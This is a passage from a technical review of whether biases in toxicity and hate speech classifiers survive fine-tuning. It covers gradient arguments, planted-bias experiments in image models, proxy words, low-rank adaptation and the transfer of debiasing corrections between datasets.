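z = w · x,  p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−z))

Here x lists the comment's features and w the weights. With a label y of 1 for toxic and 0 for harmless, the standard training loss for one comment is

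L = −y log p − (1 − y) log(1 − p)

The derivative of L with respect to z is p − y, and the derivative of z with respect to each weight is the matching feature. The gradient is therefore (p − y) × x, and one training step gives

new w = w − η (p − y) x

where η is the learning rate. If a feature is 0 in a comment, its weight does not move. If it is 0 in every target comment, the weight never moves. (Salman and colleagues describe minimising squared loss but print the gradient of the logistic loss. Both gradients are multiples of x, so the argument works either way.)

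Suppose a classifier has three features, which record whether a comment contains an insult, the word "thanks" or the identity term "gay". Training on the source data gave these features weights of 1, −1 and 2. The table shows three consecutive fine-tuning steps, with a learning rate of 1 to keep the arithmetic simple.

| Target comment contains | Label | p before the step | Weights after the step |
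|---|---|---|---|
| An insult | Toxic | 0.73 | 1.27, −1, 2 |
| "Thanks" | Harmless | 0.27 | 1.27, −1.27, 2 |
| "Gay" | Harmless | 0.88 | 1.27, −1.27, 1.12 |

A million more comments of the first two kinds would leave the third weight at exactly 2, and the classifier would still give "I am a gay man" an 88% chance of being toxic. Training on one harmless comment that contains the term lowers that to 75%, and training on two more lowers it to 44%.

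A term can also keep its bias even when it appears in the target data. Suppose "gay" and "thanks" always appear together there. Every fine-tuning step then changes both weights by the same amount, so they stay 3 apart. Once the weights reach 0.5 and −2.5, the classifier gives a comment with both words a 12% chance of being toxic, which is a good answer. But it still gives a comment with "gay" and not "thanks" a 62% chance. Target data that mention a group in only one kind of setting can therefore leave the bias in place in other settings.

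Cohen-Wang, Vendrow and Mądry (2024), in *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You*, prove where this process ends. If the loss has a minimum and the learning rate is suitable, the weights converge to

final w = w_target + the part of the source w orthogonal to the target data

The term w_target depends only on the target data, so after enough training the source has no influence on anything the target data determine. Fine-tuning often stops well before that point, so some source bias can remain even when the target data contradict it.

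A classifier that loses the source bias can still learn bias from the fine-tuning data. Based on Dixon and colleagues' figures, an estimated 58% of the Wikipedia comments containing "gay" were toxic. If the term were the only feature in those comments, training would bring its weight to log(0.58 ÷ 0.42) = 0.32, whether the source weight was 2 or −2. The classifier would still flag the term, but none of that bias would come from the source.

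### What changes in a deep network

A deep network first turns words into internal features and then combines those features into a score. Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, analyse the simplest version, with two linear layers:

score = v · (Bx)

The matrix B produces the features, and v is the output layer. The gradient for B is again built from the training inputs, so fine-tuning doesn't change the features of a word absent from those inputs. But every word shares the output layer. If an absent word has a feature value of 2 and fine-tuning lowers the output weight from 1 to 0.5, the word's score falls from 2 to 1 even though no training comment contains it. Fine-tuning can also raise the weight, which would raise the score.

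Fine-tuning can also damage useful features unevenly, just as it erases some biases and leaves others. Kumar and colleagues found that, across ten image tests, training all layers instead of only the output layer raised average accuracy on familiar kinds of image from 83% to 85% but lowered it on unfamiliar kinds from 66% to 59%.

Deep networks also generalise between inputs. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), a study of chatbots that refuse harmless requests, uses a formula by Ren and Sutherland for how training on one input changes the output for another. For a classifier with a single score, it simplifies to

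change in score for x′ ≈ −η × K(x′, x) × (p − y)

K measures how similarly the scores of the two inputs respond to a change in the model's weights. In the linear case, K is x′ · x, which is zero when two comments have no features in common. In a deep network, K is rarely zero, so training on comments that never mention a term can still strengthen or weaken the bias against it.

The linear approximation is sometimes good even for large networks. *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Malladi, Wettig and colleagues, 2022) tested 14 language tasks and found that the approximation often holds for fine-tuning when the task is posed as filling in a missing word. Many toxicity classifiers instead add a new output layer to the pretrained model, where the approximation may be worse.

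### Planted biases in image models

Images allow a cleaner test than comments because researchers can add a bias to the source data and be certain that the target data don't have it. The results are evidence about how fine-tuning works, not about toxicity.

Salman and colleagues pasted a small yellow square onto some of the dog pictures in ImageNet and trained a source model on the altered dataset. They then fine-tuned the model on other datasets without squares and counted how often adding a square made it misclassify an image it had classified correctly. As a control, they did the same with a source model trained on unaltered pictures.

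The square caused more errors in the models that came from the altered source. The effect was consistent when the researchers froze the pretrained layers and trained only the last one, and weaker when they trained all layers. Putting the square on more source images made the source model more sensitive to it, but did not consistently do the same for the fine-tuned model. The result for full fine-tuning may depend on the network, because most of the experiments used ResNet-18, and every other design they tried was less sensitive to the square when all its layers were trained.

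They also tested more natural biases. In one source dataset, dogs always appeared with people and cats never did. After fine-tuning on 485 images of dogs and 485 of cats, all without people, the model was still highly sensitive to people in the picture. In another source dataset, most of the old faces were men and most of the young faces were women. They fine-tuned a model trained on it using 10,000 faces, half old and half young within each gender included.

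| Source bias | Target data | Only last layer trained | All layers trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow square on dogs | No squares | Bias remained | Weaker bias remained |
| Yellow square on dogs | Squares spread evenly over all classes | Some bias remained | Bias removed |
| People beside dogs | No people | Bias remained | Bias remained |
| Men old, women young | Women only, ages balanced | Bias remained | Bias remained |
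| Men old, women young | Both genders, ages balanced | Bias remained | Bias remained |

The first four rows fit the linear rule fairly well. When squares appear in every class, the model can learn that a square is uninformative, but a frozen network can adjust only its last layer. If the frozen features mix the square with something useful, the last layer cannot ignore the square without also losing the useful information.

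The last row is harder to explain, because the target data contained both men and women and did not link gender to age. (The main text and the appendix differ on whether one of the plotted results used an even split of men and women or 80% women, but the bias remained in both cases.) The bias may have remained because the source model had already learned to tell old faces from young ones. It would then make few errors on the target data, so fine-tuning would change it little.

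Salman and colleagues also looked for biases that nobody had planted. Besides the tennis ball effect, they found that overlaying a chain-link pattern on CIFAR-10 images shifted the predictions of ImageNet-pretrained models towards one class, even after all layers had been fine-tuned. Models trained only on CIFAR-10 did not show this shift. This comparison is less exact than the one with the square because it removes all pretraining rather than just the fences from the pretraining data.

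### How much balanced data it takes

Wang and Russakovsky (*Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data*, 2023) are more optimistic that fine-tuning can remove a bias learned in pretraining. They pretrained one model to recognise gender in photographs of celebrities, and three control models to recognise hats, fringes and chubby faces respectively. They then fine-tuned all layers of each model on 1,024 photographs to detect one of 11 other attributes, and measured the gap in false positive rate between women and men. The gender model had a larger gap than every control for only four of the 11 attributes: earrings, brown hair, blond hair and bags under the eyes.

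More target data reduced the source's influence. The choice of pretrained model stopped affecting the gap at around 512 photographs for earrings and around 4,096 for eye bags. As in the linear proof, the models converged on whatever gap the target data produced, so the gap did not necessarily disappear.

These numbers show why the total size of a dataset can be misleading, though they don't translate directly to comments. Every photograph in the study showed a man or a woman, so all were relevant to the bias. Dixon and colleagues had 127,820 training comments, but if 0.5% contained "gay", only about 640 could directly correct a bias against the word, and many of those were toxic.

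Wang and Russakovsky also changed the balance of the target data. In one test, they fine-tuned a pretrained model called MoCo on 1,024 photographs in which women made up 20% of the people with eye bags. They then raised that share by using different photographs or by giving more weight to some of the existing ones. A negative gap in false positives means there were more for men.

| Share of women among people with eye bags | FPR gap, new photographs | AUC | FPR gap, reweighted photographs | AUC |
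|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | −0.46 | 0.88 | −0.45 | 0.89 |
| 30% | −0.27 | 0.88 | −0.34 | 0.89 |
| 40% | −0.05 | 0.85 | −0.17 | 0.86 |

This is a large improvement for a modest change in the data, though the team needed stronger changes when they had only 128 photographs. The result is weaker evidence that balancing overwrites a *source* bias, because the original target data were biased too. Much of the improvement may come from no longer teaching the model the same bias.

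One suggested explanation for Salman and colleagues' more pessimistic conclusion is their use of frozen layers. This explains the yellow square result but not the age and gender results, where the bias survived training the whole network on balanced faces.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues found that a very small fine-tuning dataset can be enough to avoid a bias if the data is free of it. In a standard collection of celebrity faces, 24% of women but only 2% of men are blond, so models learn to use gender as a clue to hair colour. The team copied photographs of women and changed only the hair in each copy. A pretrained model fine-tuned on 64 of these images did better on its worst group (such as blond men) than the same model fine-tuned on the whole collection. The bias here came from the target data, so the experiment shows how to avoid teaching a bias rather than how to erase one. Because the 64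 images included no men to correct a source bias about men, the good result suggests that the pretrained model had little such bias.

Clean data can fail to remove a bias for another reason. Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2022), in *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*, trained networks on pictures with a small box whose position revealed the correct label. A network that relies on the box and one that relies on the object can both fit the training data, but if you gradually blend the weights of one into the other, the error rises. Ordinary fine-tuning often ends at weights that can be blended with the starting weights without this rise in error. This helps explain why clean examples alone may not make a network switch to the object, though it doesn't prove that the network still uses the box.

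### Proxy words

Scrubbing may have failed in Steed and colleagues' experiment because RoBERTa learned from the remaining comments to associate words similar to "gay" with toxicity. It could then have extended that association to "gay" itself, even though those comments never used the word.

Suppose a pretrained model represents an insult as (1, 0) and "gay" as (0.8, 0.6), because people online often use them in similar sentences. Fine-tuning on toxic comments that contain the insult, in a dataset scrubbed of the word "gay", gives the first number a weight of 3 in the output layer and leaves the second at 0. The model then gives "gay" a score of 0.8 × 3 = 2.4, or a 92% chance of being toxic. Without pretraining, the two words start with unrelated random representations, so the insult's label has no systematic effect on the score for "gay".

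Proxies are words that carry information about an absent term. In *Don't Just Clean It, Proxy Clean It*, Panda, Kobren and colleagues (2022) tested whether proxies explain why scrubbing fails. They searched the Wikipedia comments for words that appear near an identity term more often than chance would predict. For "gay", these included slurs, "homophobia", "sucks", "die" and "lesbian". They then fine-tuned BERT on comments in which a mask symbol replaced either the identity terms alone or both the identity terms and their proxies. The table shows the average false positive rate across identity terms, over five runs.

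| Words masked in the training comments | Artificial sentences | Real comments |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.31% | 3.55% |
| A random 30% of words | 7.72% | 4.87% |
| Identity terms | 7.69% | 3.44% |
| Identity terms and proxies | 1.81% | 1.69% |

Masking the identity terms alone barely changed the rate, while masking the proxies as well cut it by about three quarters on the artificial sentences and half on real comments. Without masking, the classifier flagged nearly every harmless artificial sentence containing "gay". Masking both lowered that to 38% according to the paper's text, or about 18% according to a figure caption.

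Although there were fewer false positives, average accuracy on real comments that mention the groups fell from 90.7% to 89.8%, so the classifier almost certainly missed more toxic comments. This is unsurprising because many of the proxies were themselves insults. The method also finds only words that appear beside an identity term, so it can overlook words that appear in place of one, even though a pretrained model may represent those as just as similar to the term.

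Correcting bias for some words can also leave it in place for related words. In *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*, Garg, Perot and colleagues (2018) replaced 35 identity terms with one shared symbol for a small convolutional network. For 12 terms they had left out, swapping one for another still changed the toxicity score by 0.090 on average, compared with 0.091 before the treatment. The 35 treated terms got equal scores, but these could still be too high for harmless sentences. The score for "Some people are gay" fell from 0.98 to 0.61, while the score for "Some people are straight" rose from 0.02 to 0.61.

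### Larger language models and low-rank fine-tuning

Training all the weights of a large language model is expensive, so developers often use low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. It freezes each original weight matrix W and trains two thin matrices, A and B, whose product it adds:

new W = W + AB

The rank r is the width of the thin matrices. For a 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix, a rank of 8 means training 65,536 numbers instead of 16.8 million. The correction to each layer can then depend on only eight combinations of that layer's inputs, which might leave more of the source's bias in place.

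In *Low-rank finetuning for LLMs*, Das, Romanelli and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama-2 7B and OPT 1.3B on harmless replacements for the models' own toxic or stereotyped sentences about gender and sexuality. Full fine-tuning removed most of the harmful output, while low-rank fine-tuning (LoRA) left much of it, especially at the lowest ranks. However, they trained each model once, for a single pass through the data, and report one learning rate for this task. LoRA usually needs a higher learning rate than full fine-tuning, so the low-rank models may have learned too little.

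In *On Fairness of Low-Rank Adaptation of Large Models* (2024), Ding, Liu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2 7B and Mistral 7B to detect hate speech, using both low-rank adaptation (LoRA) and full fine-tuning. They used four sets of 6,081 to 13,976 posts from the Berkeley dataset and compared errors across groups. LoRA was not consistently less fair than full fine-tuning, and its rank made little difference. *FairLoRA* (2024) reports the same for image models, even at the lowest rank tested.

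The two language studies are compatible because Das and colleagues used target data meant to remove a source bias, while Ding and colleagues used ordinary training data and measured the total unfairness at the end. Equal totals don't show how much of the bias came from pretraining. A low rank doesn't prevent correction. In *PRIDE* (2025), LoRA training on news about queer people significantly reduced models' bias against queer identities. Soft prompts, which add a few trainable inputs and leave the model's weights unchanged, had no significant effect.

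Several recent studies find that the general training which turns a language model into an assistant leaves many earlier biases in place:

- *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) swapped the instruction data between pretrained models. The resulting patterns of bias depended more on the pretrained model than on the instructions. These were cognitive biases, or systematic errors in reasoning, not biases about social groups.
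- *Mitigating Biases in Language Models via Bias Unlearning* (2025) trained a correction for stereotypes on base models and found that it also worked on their instruction-tuned versions. The paper concludes that ordinary fine-tuning "cannot" change these biases, but the result shows only that this fine-tuning had not.
- *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (2026) compared three model families before and after such training. Stereotypes still depended on largely the same places in the network, and their strength changed only modestly, in directions that varied by model and type of bias.

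Instruction data probably contain few examples that contradict a stereotype, so the linear rule would predict much the same outcome. None of the three studies measured which harmless comments a toxicity classifier flags.

### Conditions that favour persistence

A source bias is more likely to survive in a toxicity classifier under these conditions:

- Few target comments use the identity term harmlessly, or they all use it in the same kind of setting. This has the best support, from the linear proof, the planted biases and the scrubbing experiment.
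- The target data label as toxic many words that the pretrained model treats as similar to the term. The evidence for this comes from toxicity classifiers themselves.
- The target data contain the same association as the source. Wang and Russakovsky found that a biased source mattered more when the attribute was strongly correlated with gender in the target data, so a new dataset built from a search for slurs would be a poor cure.
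- The biased clue is easier to learn than the real one. In the same study, the source's bias had more effect on attributes that were harder to see than gender. By analogy, an identity term may be an easier clue than sarcasm, which would make datasets of implicit abuse especially vulnerable, though the image results can't confirm this.
- Training changes the model very little, because most layers are frozen, the learning rate is low or training stops early. A low rank may have the same effect, but the evidence on that is mixed.
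- The source model learned from labels. *Variation of Gender Biases in Visual Recognition Models Before and After Finetuning* found that image models pretrained on labelled pictures were more likely to keep their biases than models pretrained without labels. If text models behave the same way, a bias learned from one set of labelled comments could be harder to remove than one learned from general web text.

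## Does bias, or its correction, pass from one labelled dataset to the next?

Both bias and its correction can pass from one dataset to the next, but training on the second dataset usually weakens them. In the clearest result, a hate speech classifier wrongly flagged 23.0% of harmless news sentences about social groups when its first round of training left the bias in place, and 18.8% when a correction reduced the bias in that round. Correcting the final classifier directly usually works better. Some corrections have no effect on bias on a second dataset, or make it worse.

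### Two rounds of fine-tuning

In successive fine-tuning, a developer trains a classifier on dataset A, replaces its final layer with a new one with random weights, and trains the whole model on dataset B. Anything that passes from A to B has to be in the encoder, the layers below the final one that turn a comment into internal features.

To measure what passes from a source dataset to a target dataset, researchers need three classifiers. One is trained only on the target, one is trained on the source first (ordinary transfer), and one is trained on the same source with a correction that reduces its bias (corrected transfer). Comparing the two transfer classifiers isolates the bias because both are trained on the same comments, whereas comparing ordinary transfer with the target-only classifier mixes the source's bias with the benefit of extra data. *Textual Data Bias Detection and Mitigation*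 (2025) criticises studies that compare a debiased model with one that was not fine-tuned, since fine-tuning can itself change a model's bias.

### Starting from a less biased dataset

Park, Shin and Fung (2018), in *Reducing Gender Bias in Abusive Language Detection*, tried to reduce gender bias by training first on a better dataset, 60,000 tweets from the Founta dataset. They then trained on their target data, about 18,000 tweets from the Waseem and Hovy collection, a third of them sexist. They tested the classifiers on 576 pairs of template sentences that differed only in gender, such as "He is happy" and "She is happy". With only two groups, the false positive equality difference (FPED) equals the difference between their false positive rates, so an FPED of 0.263 means a gap of about 26 percentage points.

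They used three types of neural network: a convolutional network (CNN); a gated recurrent unit (GRU), which reads a sentence word by word; and a GRU with attention, which gives some words more weight. The table shows the average FPED over ten runs.

| Method | CNN | GRU | GRU with attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.263 | 0.254 | 0.306 |
| Gender information removed from the embeddings | 0.337 | 0.270 | 0.330 |
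| Founta data first | 0.240 | 0.181 | 0.212 |
| Copies of tweets with genders swapped | 0.104 | 0.040 | 0.098 |
| Founta data first, and genders swapped | 0.122 | 0.095 | 0.065 |

Training on the Founta data before the sexist tweets lowered the gap by 9% to 31%. Classifiers trained only on the Founta data had gaps of 0.021 to 0.037 on the same templates, so most of the bias returned during training on the sexist tweets. Swapping genders in the target data reduced the gap much more, and adding the Founta data to that made two of the three networks worse. The paper's headline reduction of 90–98% comes from combinations of methods, not from transfer.

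Even the modest improvement may not come from the source's lower bias. Park and colleagues had no equally large but more biased source for comparison, so the improvement could come from the extra data. The untreated classifiers were also poor at recognising abuse in the templates, with an AUC of about 0.63, where 0.5 is guessing. Training on the Founta data raised this to 0.76 for both GRUs, and reducing errors of every kind could itself narrow the gap between groups.

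In their survey, Garg and colleagues repeated the experiment and added the Davidson dataset as a second target. They write that transfer raised F1 but widened the gaps in false positives (FPED) and in missed toxic posts (FNED). Their figures only partly support this. Each cell in the table gives the result for gender swapping first, then the result for transfer.

| Target | Network | F1 | FPED | FNED |
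|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waseem and Hovy | CNN | 0.890 → 0.875 | 0.080 → 0.090 | 0.555 → 0.600 |
| Waseem and Hovy | GRU | 0.882 → 0.818 | 0.130 → 0.166 | 0.427 → 0.723 |
| Waseem and Hovy | GRU with attention | 0.881 → 0.885 | 0.130 → 0.107 | 0.456 → 0.487 |
| Davidson | CNN | 0.925 → 0.940 | 0.016 → 0.056 | 1.476 → 0.149 |
| Davidson | GRU | 0.914 → 0.679 | 0.065 → 0.712 | 1.370 → 1.000 |
| Davidson | GRU with attention | 0.916 → 0.906 | 0.057 → 0.123 | 1.366 → 0.182 |

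F1 was higher with transfer in only two of the six cases. The FPED was higher in five, but the FNED was higher only for the Waseem and Hovy target and was lower for the Davidson one.

The overall miss rate and the rates for each gender apparently come from different texts, so a large FNED in the reproduction may reflect the difference between tweets and templates rather than between men and women. If a test contains only sentences about men and women, the FNED cannot exceed 1, but one GRU that missed 100% of toxic posts had an FNED of 1.821. Had all the rates come from the same sentences, both genders would also have had a 100% miss rate and the FNED would have been zero. The reproduction therefore gives little evidence for or against transfer.

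### Correcting the source

Jin, Barbieri and colleagues (2021), in *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning*, added the missing comparison between ordinary and corrected transfer. They started from RoBERTa and worked mainly with four toxicity datasets:

- The Gab Hate Corpus has posts from Gab, a social network with a large far-right following. Jin and colleagues trained on 22,767 of them, about 9% hateful.
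- The Stormfront dataset comes from a white supremacist forum and has 7,896 training examples.
- The Founta and Davidson datasets, with 41,191 and 17,994 training tweets, served for the experiments on AAE.

They corrected the source in two ways. The first, explanation regularisation, penalises a classifier for relying on listed words. Kennedy and others introduced it in *Contextualizing Hate Speech Classifiers with Post-hoc Explanation* (2020). The training loss becomes

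loss = classification loss + α Σ φ(w, x)²

where the sum covers every listed word w in comment x, and φ is the change in the model's output when w is removed. Suppose that deleting "Muslim" from a harmless sentence lowers the output by 0.5. With α at 0.03, the value used for hate speech, the penalty is 0.03 × 0.25 = 0.0075. If the word changes the output by only 0.1, the penalty falls to 0.0003. The classifier therefore has a reason to use the rest of the sentence. According to *Reproducibility Report* (2021), the method does shift importance from group names to more general signs of hate, such as dehumanising language. Jin and colleagues penalised 25 identity terms in the hate speech datasets and 50 words typical of AAE in the Founta data.

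The second method, adversarial debiasing, adds an opponent to the training. The opponent tries to work out from the encoder's features whether a tweet is in AAE, and the encoder learns to make that impossible while still helping the classifier:

minimise over encoder and classifier, maximise over opponent: classification loss − opponent's loss

The paper prints a plus sign, which would make the opponent try to guess wrongly, but this is probably a misprint because the text describes the usual roles. *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Xia, Field and Tsvetkov, 2020) had earlier applied the method to dialect bias.

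### From one hate speech dataset to another

Jin and colleagues trained models on Stormfront and then on the Gab Hate Corpus, and also in the opposite order. They measured bias on 77,000 template sentences and on harmless *New York Times* sentences that mention an identity term. The template gap is the sum of the differences for 25 terms, so a total of 20 is an average of 0.8 percentage points per term. The table gives the mean and standard deviation of six runs.

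| Training | Gab: template gap | Gab: news sentences flagged | Stormfront: template gap | Stormfront: news sentences flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target only | 20.0 ± 5.7 | 27.9% ± 7.3 | 11.5 ± 5.1 | 26.9% ± 10 |
| Ordinary transfer | 14.0 ± 0.8 | 33.3% ± 10.6 | 8.3 ± 2.5 | 23.0% ± 1.1 |
| Corrected transfer | 12.2 ± 3.3 | 24.7% ± 4.8 | 6.9 ± 1.1 | 18.8% ± 1.1 |
| Target only, corrected directly | 4.2 ± 1.6 | 18.8% ± 11 | 3.8 ± 0.4 | 16.3% ± 8.0 |

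With Gab as the target, corrected transfer lowered the template gap by 7.8 points. Ordinary transfer lowered it by 6.0, so about three quarters of the improvement came from the extra dataset and only 1.8 points from the correction. Those 1.8 points are also the estimate of how much of Stormfront's bias passed to the Gab classifier, but the standard error is about 1.4, so the true value could be zero. The pattern was similar with Stormfront as the target, where the extra data lowered the gap by 3.3 points and the correction lowered it by another 1.4.

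Training on an uncorrected hate speech dataset reduced the bias. A source dataset can pass on a bias and still improve a classifier overall, because more examples make the classifier less dependent on any single word.

The news sentences provide better evidence of transfer. With Stormfront as the target, the correction lowered the share of wrong flags by 4.2 points, more than six times the standard error, and accounted for about half of the total improvement. With Gab as the target, ordinary transfer increased wrong flags and the correction more than reversed that increase, but the runs varied too much to be sure.

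Direct correction gave the lowest average bias in every column of the table, but it lowered F1 on the Gab data from 49.6 to 43.4. With corrected transfer, F1 was 49.9. Jin and colleagues also tried setting the embeddings of the 25 identity terms to zero before training on Gab. This reduced the template gap to 12.0, about as far as corrected transfer did, but F1 fell to 43.8.

Correcting the source dataset adds little once a developer has corrected the target. With Gab as the target, the template gap was 3.4 after correcting both datasets, compared with 4.2 after correcting only the target. With Stormfront as the target, the gap was slightly larger after correcting both, at 4.5 compared with 3.8.

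These tests use the same identity terms that the correction penalised, so they don't show whether the correction helps with other groups. On Stormfront's own test comments, transferring the correction made almost no difference. The gap was 18.1 without transfer, 17.8 with ordinary transfer and 18.0 with corrected transfer, while direct correction lowered it to 13.4. Jin and colleagues consider this measure less reliable because it uses far fewer comments.

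A correction should transfer most easily when the source and target are alike. To test this, the team used one half of the Gab data as the source and the other half as the target. The template gap was 21.5 without transfer, 17.7 with ordinary transfer, 10.0 with corrected transfer and 4.8 with direct correction. This time the correction accounted for 7.7 of the 11.5 points of improvement, well beyond the variation between runs. Even so, after the second round of training, corrected transfer left a gap about twice as large as direct correction did.

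### Dialect, occupations and several biases at once

For dialect bias, Jin and colleagues went from the Founta dataset to the Davidson dataset. They tested the classifiers on 20,000 tweets that the Blodgett dialect tool rated as very likely to be AAE, and counted every flag as an error. (In a sample they checked by hand, 93% of the tweets were clearly harmless.)

| Training | AAE tweets flagged |
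|---|---|
| Davidson only | 21.2% |
| Ordinary transfer | 21.0% |
| Corrected transfer, explanation regularisation | 19.7% |
| Corrected transfer, adversarial | 18.8% |
| Davidson only, corrected directly, explanation regularisation | 23.4% |
| Davidson only, corrected directly, adversarial | 22.5% |

Here the correction accounted for nearly all of the improvement, and using a corrected source worked better than direct correction, which made the results worse. However, the test has no tweets in other dialects of English, so it can't distinguish a classifier with a smaller dialect gap from one that flags fewer tweets of every kind.

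Two other results are reasons for caution. A source that combined Founta with Stormfront lowered the rate to 18.9% without any correction. When the team split the Founta data in half, the classifier flagged more AAE tweets after corrected transfer (28.9% with the adversarial method) than without transfer (26.4%). It is unclear why a correction would transfer to a different dataset but not to the other half of the same one.

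The worst result came from the least similar pair of tasks, guessing people's occupations from short biographies (the source) and coreference resolution (the target). The F1 gap between sentences that fit gender stereotypes about jobs and sentences that contradict them was 8.0 points without transfer, 10.5 with ordinary transfer and 9.3 with corrected transfer. The correction may have removed part of the harm, but the classifier was still fairer without transfer.

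Correcting several biases at once was unreliable too. When the team corrected identity-term bias in the Gab data and dialect bias in Founta together, the Stormfront template gap was between 8.4 and 8.9, compared with 11.0 under ordinary transfer. With Stormfront and Founta as the sources and Gab as the target, one combination of methods made no difference and the other raised the gap from 12.4 to 21.3. When the team also corrected a third bias, about gender and occupation, one version failed at coreference in five of six runs. The paper's best coreference figure, a difference of 4.9 points, comes from the one run that worked.

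### Why freezing the encoder did not reliably help

If training on the target weakens the correction, one remedy is to freeze the corrected encoder and train only the new final layer. Jin and colleagues tried this, and also tried a milder penalty on moving the weights away from their starting values.

| Source → target | Measure | Encoder frozen | Changes penalised | Everything trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
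| Stormfront → Gab | Template gap | 7.8 | 14.2 | 12.2 |
| Stormfront → Gab | News sentences flagged | 15.6% | 28.1% | 24.7% |
| Gab → Stormfront | Template gap | 8.2 | 6.7 | 6.9 |
| Gab → Stormfront | News sentences flagged | 35.4% | 19.6% | 18.8% |
| Founta → Davidson | AAE tweets flagged | 35.2% | 20.1% | 18.8% |

Freezing the encoder reduced the bias in the first pair but made it worse in the other two. It also made the classifiers less accurate, with accuracy on the Davidson data falling from 91.2% to 83.3%. The team suggests that a frozen encoder can't form the new features that the target needs, so the final layer relies on simple but misleading clues. A frozen encoder keeps what it learned from the source, but the new final layer can still combine those features in a biased way.

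Jin and colleagues also examined why the correction survives ordinary fine-tuning at all. They tracked φ, the importance of the identity terms, and its gradient, which measures how strongly φ responds to small changes in the encoder's weights. One training step with learning rate η changes φ by roughly

Δφ ≈ −η ∇φ · ∇L, so |Δφ| ≤ η × ‖∇φ‖ × ‖∇L‖

where L is the loss on the target data. If the gradient ∇φ is half as large, the most that one step can do to the word's importance is also halved. In the corrected encoder, both φ and its gradient were small at the start and stayed small throughout training. The correction had therefore made the classifier less reliant on identity terms and also slower to become reliant on them again.

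This second kind of protection requires a deep network. In a linear classifier, removing a word changes the total by exactly that word's weight, so the gradient is 1 whatever the weight is. A correction could set the weight to zero but could not make it harder to change. The explanation is plausible, but the team did not alter the gradient separately to test whether it was the cause. The limit also applies only to each step, so thousands of small steps in the same direction could still restore the bias.

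Agarwal, Veerubhotla and Bansal (2023), in *PEFTDebias*, call the loss of a correction during later training "fairness forgetting". To prevent it, they trained small add-on modules for BERT on text with group names swapped, then froze the modules and fine-tuned the rest of the model. On the Gab data, the best module cut the gap between posts with racial terms and all posts from 1.01 to 0.54, on the paper's scale. When they reused modules trained on Gab for a second hate speech dataset, the gap was 0.31 to 0.34, compared with 0.34 for ordinary fine-tuning. They conclude that the modules work across datasets, but the differences are too small to support that when the paper gives no measure of variation between runs.

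### Why a labelled source does more than altered embeddings

These results may seem to conflict with Steed and colleagues' finding that altering a pretrained model did little to change which terms a toxicity classifier over-flagged. The contrast is sharper in Park and colleagues' experiment because they tried both approaches on the same target. Removing gender information from the embeddings increased the gap for all three networks, while training on another labelled dataset reduced it.

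The difference probably comes from what each method teaches the model. Removing an association between "woman" and certain other words doesn't teach a model when a sentence about women is abusive. If the target data then link the word to sexism, the model has learned nothing to counter that link. A labelled source contains both toxic and harmless comments that mention the groups, and explanation regularisation makes the encoder base its decision on words other than the group names. The target task needs the same skill, so training on the target is less likely to undo it. The split Gab data and the failure on coreference both fit this explanation, though one failed pair of tasks is not much evidence that similarity is what matters.

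The two lines of research also agree that the target data have a strong influence. Jin and colleagues kept all the target comments with identity terms, so their classifiers could relearn the bias. Corrected transfer left a larger template gap on average than direct correction did, both from Stormfront to Gab and from Gab to Stormfront.

### Bias shift

A correction can also move a bias to different words. Garg and colleagues call this bias shift and demonstrate it with a method that Badjatiya and others proposed. The method swaps words associated with toxicity for more general ones from WordNet, a database of word meanings, so "muslim" and "woman" become "being". This is meant to keep a classifier from learning a bias against the original words, since it never sees them in training.

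Garg and colleagues applied it to the Waseem and Hovy dataset and trained BERTweet, a model pretrained on tweets. They measured the result with pinned bias, which gives the classifier one word at a time:

pB = average over words t of |p(toxic | t) − limit|

The limit can be set so that only probabilities above 0.5 count. A word with a probability of 0.7 then adds 0.2 before averaging, and a word with 0.4 adds nothing.

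| Words tested | Original data | After replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Original words, such as "muslim" | 0.027 | 0 |
| General words, such as "being" | 0.002 | 0.016 |

Some of the bias had moved from the original words to the general words, which now appeared in all the toxic tweets that used to contain the original ones. Anyone who tested only the original words would wrongly conclude that the bias had disappeared. If a developer used this dataset as a source, the next classifier could inherit the bias against the general words without anyone having tested for it.

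The demonstration covers only one method, one dataset and about twenty original words. With so few words, if the limit was 0.5, a single word with a toxicity probability near 1 could account for almost all of the 0.027. The test also used isolated words rather than sentences. Garg and colleagues suspect that other methods have the same problem but did not test them. To fix this method, they suggest adding random new posts that contain the general words, since posts with "being" are much less likely to be toxic than posts with "muslim".

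*No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?* (2025) tested four debiasing methods on ten language models and found a similar effect between types of bias. Reducing one, such as gender bias, often increased another, such as religious bias. The tests measured stereotypes, not errors in detecting toxicity.

### Do corrections hold on new datasets?

A correction can fail on a new dataset even when the classifier is not retrained. Zhou, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection*, debiased classifiers on the Founta data and tested them on 12,000 tweets from the survey collection that Sap and colleagues had used. They measured the gap as the share of African American authors' tweets that the classifier flagged minus the share for white authors.

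| Training data or method | Harmless AAE tweets flagged, Founta test | Gap between authors, new tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Original data | 16.8% | 5.4 points |
| Training against a model that sees only dialect | 16.1% | 5.1 points |
| Random third of the data | 16.7% | 5.0 points |
| Third that simple classifiers find less predictable (AFLite) | 16.8% | 4.3 points |
| Third that the model finds hardest | 13.7% | 5.3 points |
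| Some AAE tweets relabelled | 12.7% | 3.7 points |

Keeping only the hardest tweets was the best automatic method on the Founta test, but it hardly changed the gap on new tweets. AFLite had no effect on the Founta test but narrowed the gap on the new tweets. A developer who chose between the two by their Founta results would have picked the one that worked less well on new tweets.

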